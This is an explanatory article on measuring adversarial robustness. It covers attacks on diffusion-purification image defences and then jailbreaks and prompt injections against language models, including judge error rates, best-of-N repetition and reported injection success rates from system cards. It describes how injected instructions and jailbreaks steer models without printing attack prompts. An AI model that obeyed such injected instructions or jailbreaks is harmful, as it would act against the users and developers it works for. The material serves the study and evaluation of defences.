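
For an L∞ budget, such a script is simple. It subtracts each original image from its altered version, confirms that no value differs by more than 8/255, and checks that all pixel values are still valid. It then runs the defended model on the saved images and counts the wrong labels, repeating the run if the model is randomized. The script has to load the original images from the dataset. A check inside the faulty PGD function would have passed in all 20 rounds, because that function received the wrong image as the original.

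### The designer's reply

Fort accepts that correctly bounded attacks can hurt the defence, but says it keeps meaningful robustness. He says Zhang and colleagues tested a weaker network from a public demonstration. He attacked a version that used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152 and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. Both results can be right, since they concern different networks. But an accuracy slightly above 20% would be less than half of the original claim, and it is another upper bound because it comes from the designer's own attack.

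His second argument was that some changes within 8/255 seemed to alter what people saw as well, so the model's answer shouldn't always count as an error. At a lecture, he showed an attacked picture of a house that the model classified as a road, and an attacked picture of the sea that it classified as a mountain. The audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly chose the same classes as the model. If the picture of the house now looks like a road, it is unfair to count "road" as a mistake. This is a weakness of a fixed budget, especially for images 32 pixels wide. But we can't tell from two pictures and a short list of answers how many of the successful attacks also changed what people saw.

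### Purifying images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before classification. Their defence, DiffPure, adds a limited amount of noise to the image and has the diffusion model remove it. If x is the input, the noisy version is

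x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

where η is Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as more noise is added. The noise is meant to drown the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model is meant to restore a natural image. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, but too much also removes the object. In later tests by *ADBM* (2024), raising the number of noise steps from 100 to 150 increased DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 92.4% to 87.9%.

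Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as noise is added. They did not prove that the distributions become close at the noise levels used in practice. With 100 steps of a standard schedule, the noise on each pixel value is about five times as large as the biggest change allowed at 8/255. Unlike the noise, however, the attacker's changes to the 3,072 values are coordinated, so changing every value by the maximum still shifts the noisy image by about ten standard deviations of the noise along the direction of the attack. The defence therefore depends heavily on how the diffusion model handles such an image.

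Testing this defence is difficult because the gradient must pass back through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recomputes those results by solving a second equation in the opposite direction and needs only a constant amount of memory. The gradient is accurate if the numerical solver's errors are small. They reported gains over adversarial training, measured under AutoAttack, of up to 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 points on ImageNet.

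### Better gradients

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, doubted the gradients from the adjoint method. They replaced it with a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. They then ran 200 steps of PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 random draws at each step. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with surrogate gradients. The accuracy of GDMP, a purifier that also uses the input to guide the denoising, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%.

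The surrogate gradient is only approximate, so the comparison alone does not show how wrong the adjoint method is. SODEF, a defence that uses no diffusion model, allows a cleaner test because it is small enough to compute exact gradients. Its accuracy was 57.8% with the adjoint method and 49.3% with the exact gradient. The same classifier without SODEF scored 53.7%, so SODEF seemed to improve accuracy when tested with the adjoint method but reduced it when tested with the exact gradient.

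Lee and Kim also found that two common attacks worked poorly against DiffPure. Its accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack and 81.5% under BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend in 2018. They recommend PGD with averaging, using exact gradients where memory allows.

Other groups obtained similar figures for DiffPure. *DiffAttack* (2023) computed the gradient in segments and added a loss on the intermediate images, which lowered the original 70.6% to 46.9%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients and averaging, and found that DiffPure and GDMP did worse than originally claimed.

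Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that even these attacks used faulty gradients. They list several errors in earlier code:

- Some attacks averaged over too few random draws, which left the gradient noisy.
- A widely used library rounded the time steps, so the forward and backward calculations could call the diffusion model at slightly different times.
- Code for guided purifiers could use different random numbers in the two calculations.
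- Existing code ignored the path by which the input guides the denoising. Following it requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default.

The last error matters most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates its image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Without the guidance path, the attacker gets no meaningful gradient. Its designers reported 92.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. After Kassis and colleagues restored the path, accuracy fell to 25.8% when the defence decided by majority vote over 128 runs, and to 2.7% when a single wrong run counted as a successful attack.

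They also offer an explanation of why accurate gradients work so well. A diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attack that follows the gradient through it can make it generate features of the wrong class. DiffPure's designers had assumed that the diffusion model would always produce natural images.

### How many random runs should count

DiffPure draws new noise each time it runs, so the same image may get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next. Most early evaluations ran the finished adversarial example through the defence once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected that this ignores an attacker who submits the same image again. They proposed testing each image N times and counting the defence as broken on that image if any run mislabels it. Kassis and colleagues also use this rule and add a majority vote over several runs, which changes the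 defence and multiplies the computation it needs.

If a model mislabels an altered image with probability q on each run, independently, the image's chance of counting as robust depends heavily on the rule:

| q | One run | No errors in ten runs | At most five errors in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 95% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 37% |

Kassis and colleagues call scoring by a single run invalid, which goes a little too far. A single run is weak evidence about any one image, but over several hundred images it gives a fair estimate of how often one try succeeds, which is the right measure if the attacker gets only one. A spammer can resend a message many times, and for that attacker the any-failure rule is better, though it sets no natural limit on the number of tries. That number therefore belongs in the threat model, along with the budget.

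The next table gives their results for the standard attack with corrected gradients, on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

| Defence | No errors in ten runs | Majority vote over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP | 7.0% | 16.8% |

The choice of rule changes DiffPure's result by 22 points, and the gradient code matters about as much. Under the any-failure rule, Wang, Fu and colleagues had measured 36.9% with a full-gradient attack, compared with 17.2% here, although they used PGD and the later test used AutoAttack. In a separate test with one run per image, Kassis and colleagues got 48.1% with corrected gradients, close to the 46.8% that Lee and Kim had measured with approximate ones. Much of the later fall below 20% therefore seems to come from the stricter rule.

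The two groups also disagree about the attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over all random runs pulls the search in conflicting directions, so their attack, DiffHammer, concentrates on the runs that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues reply that correct gradients make this unnecessary. With their gradients, DiffHammer did worse than the standard attack on GDMP under majority vote. But it did better on DiffPure under the any-failure rule, where it reduced robust accuracy to 10.2%, compared with 17.2% for the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, but this one is 18 of 256 images, which seems too many to dismiss as chance.

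### Where purification stands in 2026

Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. No purifier they tested kept more than 3.2% accuracy against it, even under majority vote. These results aren't comparable with the others, because the attack limits the change by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, rather than by ε. For the original claim about robustness at 8/255, the relevant majority-vote figure for DiffPure is still 39.5%.

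Many researchers who work on purification have accepted the criticism and kept developing the method. *ADBM* calls the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and proposes a new purifier, as Lee and Kim had done. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) acknowledges that earlier work overestimated the gains, and says that randomness and the computation needed for full gradients make evaluation particularly hard. Kassis and colleagues themselves still consider purification promising because it preserves accuracy on unaltered images better than earlier purifiers did.

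*TARO* (2026) reports that the smooth attack reduces a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, while its own purifier stays substantially more robust. The purifier also withstood images optimised to fool that version of DiffPure, but this is a weaker test because the images were not optimised against the purifier itself. Both results come from the purifier's designers, so for now they are the same kind of evidence as DiffPure's 70.6% in 2022, before other groups attacked it.

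## Measuring robustness in language models

Attacking a language model means searching for a prompt that makes it write or do something its developer has forbidden. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply with a harmful request. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden goals that the attack achieved.

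The attacker's problem is still an inner maximisation. If f(s) is the model's answer to a prompt s, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the attacker wants

max over allowed prompts s of h( f(s) )

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this version of the problem is harder to define, solve and evaluate than the one for images. The search is weaker, researchers have not agreed on which prompts to allow, and h is a matter of opinion.

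### Searching over text

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The main difficulty in searching for an attack is that there are no intermediate values between two tokens, so an attacker can't change a token slightly. Neighbouring pixel values have almost the same effect, so an image attacker can take a small step and compute a new gradient. The number of candidates matters less. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, an attacker can fill 20 places in 10^100 ways, far fewer than the 10^3780 possible images around one CIFAR-10 photograph.

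The network turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and an attacker with full access can compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to those numbers. If e(a) and e(b) are the embeddings of tokens a and b, the predicted effect of replacing a with b is

change in loss ≈ ( e(b) − e(a) ) · ∇L

The gradient's prediction is reliable only for short moves in embedding space, and swapping one token for another can be a long move. Suppose each embedding is a single number e, the current token is at 0, two alternatives are at −2 and 2, and the loss is e − ½e³. The slope at 0 is 1, so the gradient predicts that switching to the token at 2 will raise the loss by 2. That switch actually lowers the loss by 2, and switching to the token at −2 raises it by 2.

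Rando and colleagues describe such searches as extremely inefficient and close to random. They also cite a 2024 finding that people still wrote better attacks on language models than programs did, whereas automated attacks on images had long outperformed people.

The loss is also only a proxy. Since h has no formula, attacks often maximise the probability that the answer begins by agreeing to the request. A model can agree and then write nothing harmful, so the highest-scoring prompt may not be a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same mismatch between loss and success in attacks on image defences.

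An attack on an image model must succeed if it can change the image without limit, which gives testers a useful check on the attack. This check is also unavailable for language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* points out that automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the prompt and no defence on the model. The tester also cannot be sure that a meaningful success is possible. Asking a model to repeat a harmful text would technically produce harmful output, but it would reveal no new weakness.

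### No agreed budget

A norm limit makes sense for images because a large enough change to an image can change the right answer. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is no longer a mistake. A language model's ban on giving instructions for making explosives applies to every prompt, so researchers almost always let the attacker use any prompt, and some also let the attacker retrain the model. They therefore have no norm limit ε to plot robustness against, and two success rates can come from attackers who put in very different amounts of effort.

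Certificates give a lower bound on the robustness of image classifiers, but they are even harder to compute for language models, which are larger. Evaluators are left with the upper bound from attacks, which is valid only if the attacks recorded as successful did succeed.

### Errors by automated judges

Checking a wrong label takes a moment, but nobody has time to read thousands of answers, so testers usually have another language model, called a judge, decide which ones are harmful. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the measured success rate is on average

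TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In one constructed example, attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured success rates are 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the second is safer. These rates imply that the judge flags 90% of the first system's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second.

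False alarms matter most when attacks rarely work. If α is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the measured rate is almost 6%. Missed successes have the opposite effect. With an α of 40%, a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 2%, the measured rate is only about 25%. A tester who knows both error rates can correct the figure:

α = ( measured rate − FPR ) / ( TPR − FPR )

However, the error rates have to come from the same model and the same attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook one model's safe answers for harmful ones, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence that filters the model's output with something similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because the judge misses the same harmful answers that the filter lets through.

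*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human raters. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and collected human ratings for 6,642 answers that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, the raters considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives two figures for their average accuracy, 53% and 57%.

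The coin-flip comparison is a little harsh on the judges. StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer in the sample, so the test left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The raters also counted an answer as harmful if it complied with the request, even if its instructions would never work, so a judge with a stricter standard would score lower without being wrong. The study is good evidence that false alarms can inflate success rates, but nobody rated the answers that StrongREJECT had passed, so it can't show how many real successes StrongREJECT missed.

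To correct for false alarms, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by its precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the best-of-N attack, which makes many randomly varied attempts, had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction suits a test that stops at the first flagged answer. If 22% of flagged answers are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten flagged answers to the same request is harmful. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request.

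Adding more judges helps less than one might hope because they make the same mistakes. On answers that all the other judges misjudged, the remaining judge's accuracy was as low as 17%.

Even a perfect judge would give a misleading figure if the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" political requests from a published test and found that complying with only one would clearly violate the developer's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

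### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. The figure of 392 attempts comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. The comparison reported 89% success for one method, counting the best of 392 answers to each request, and 31% for a rival, counting a single answer.

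Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B 160 requests, 50 times each and with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best reached 88% on this model and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak has to beat plain repetition to count as effective.

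The formula assumes that every request has the same p, which is rarely true. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) lets the probability P of a safe answer vary between prompts, which gives

success within k attempts = 1 − E[ P^k ]

where E is the average over prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the variation with a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for rates between 0 and 1. In every row of this table, the average success rate for a single attempt is 1%.

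| How the success rate varies between requests | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 9.6% | 63% |
| Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99 | 9.2% | 50% |
| Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9 | 7.0% | 22% |
| 100% for one request in 100, 0% for the rest | 1.0% | 1% |

The success rate for a single attempt isn't enough to predict what a persistent attacker would achieve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for that model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent and every test case were equally easy to break, a 4.7% rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Those figures are ceilings, because differences between cases lower the success rate over repeated attempts when the average stays the same. Since the reported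 rates are lower, some of the test cases must have been much harder to break than the average suggests.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. The best-of-N attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts per request. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms in 10,000 attempts, and the attack would appear to succeed on nearly every request.

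### What system cards reported in 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, has a section on attackers who adapt. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, prompt injections against the model in a graphical interface succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts. The success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those last two figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If the earlier test was the same size, a different outcome in one scenario would change the 200-attempt success rate by about 7 percentage points.

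Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes prompt-injection results with extended thinking and no added safeguards. It gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
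| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

The success rates per attempt for coding and computer use are almost the same, but the attacker broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the computer-use scenarios. All of the roughly 15 successful computer-use attempts were in that scenario. A card that reported only the success rate per attempt would not have shown this difference.

The card lists all three tests under adaptive attackers, but the coding attacker's makers tuned it against earlier models, on the same 40 scenarios, and then transferred it to Opus 5. Researchers who test image defences would call this a transfer attack, and an attacker tuned on Opus 5 itself might do better. In other ways the test favoured the attacker, which could practise on the exact scenarios and make 200 attempts without being noticed.

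Anthropic also ran a fixed set of 1,130 attacks from a red-teaming competition in which people attacked a range of models. The chance of success within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had safeguards. Anthropic warns in the card that a model can do well on known attacks and still fail against new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues re-evaluated 12 published language-model defences with adaptive attacks and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

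None of the 1,290 attempts to attack Opus 5 during web browsing succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. This result covers only the attacks in that test. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

Reporting prompt-injection results separately for each setting seems to be unusual. In writing about Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat said that other developers did not do this.

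### Small problems or realistic tests

In the web-browsing test, a program checked whether the injected instruction had worked, so the result didn't depend on a judge's opinion. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* calls for far more research on goals of this sort. It suggests testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which software can detect easily. It also suggests training a model to reveal a key only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The tester then knows that a successful prompt exists, so a failed search must be due to a weakness in the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues' planted images provide the same certainty for classifiers. Testers would need to set the difficulty carefully, though, because a random string of tokens may be much harder to find than a persuasive sentence.

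Rando and colleagues also favour small, formal problems for scientific work. Researchers have studied norm-bounded changes to images for a decade without solving the problem. If researchers can't make progress on such a well-defined problem, Rando and colleagues see little hope for the vaguer problems of language models. They accept that demonstrating an attack on a real system is valuable when the harm is clear, even if nobody can quantify it.

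Both papers also present the opposing case. Some image defences that did well within a norm limit failed when an attacker changed the colours. In language models, people found simple rewordings that automated attacks had missed and that got past most leading models' safeguards. Real products also add filters and monitoring, which a test of the model alone leaves out. Researchers who studied only hidden keys could make steady progress on them while deployed systems stayed easy to attack.

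Realistic testing is better for finding faults, since one confirmed success is enough to prove that a fault exists. It is much less useful for showing that a model is safe, because the success rate a developer reports, such as 0.5% of attempts, depends on the attacker as well as the model. Only tasks with a known solution can reveal how often that attacker misses an attack that exists.
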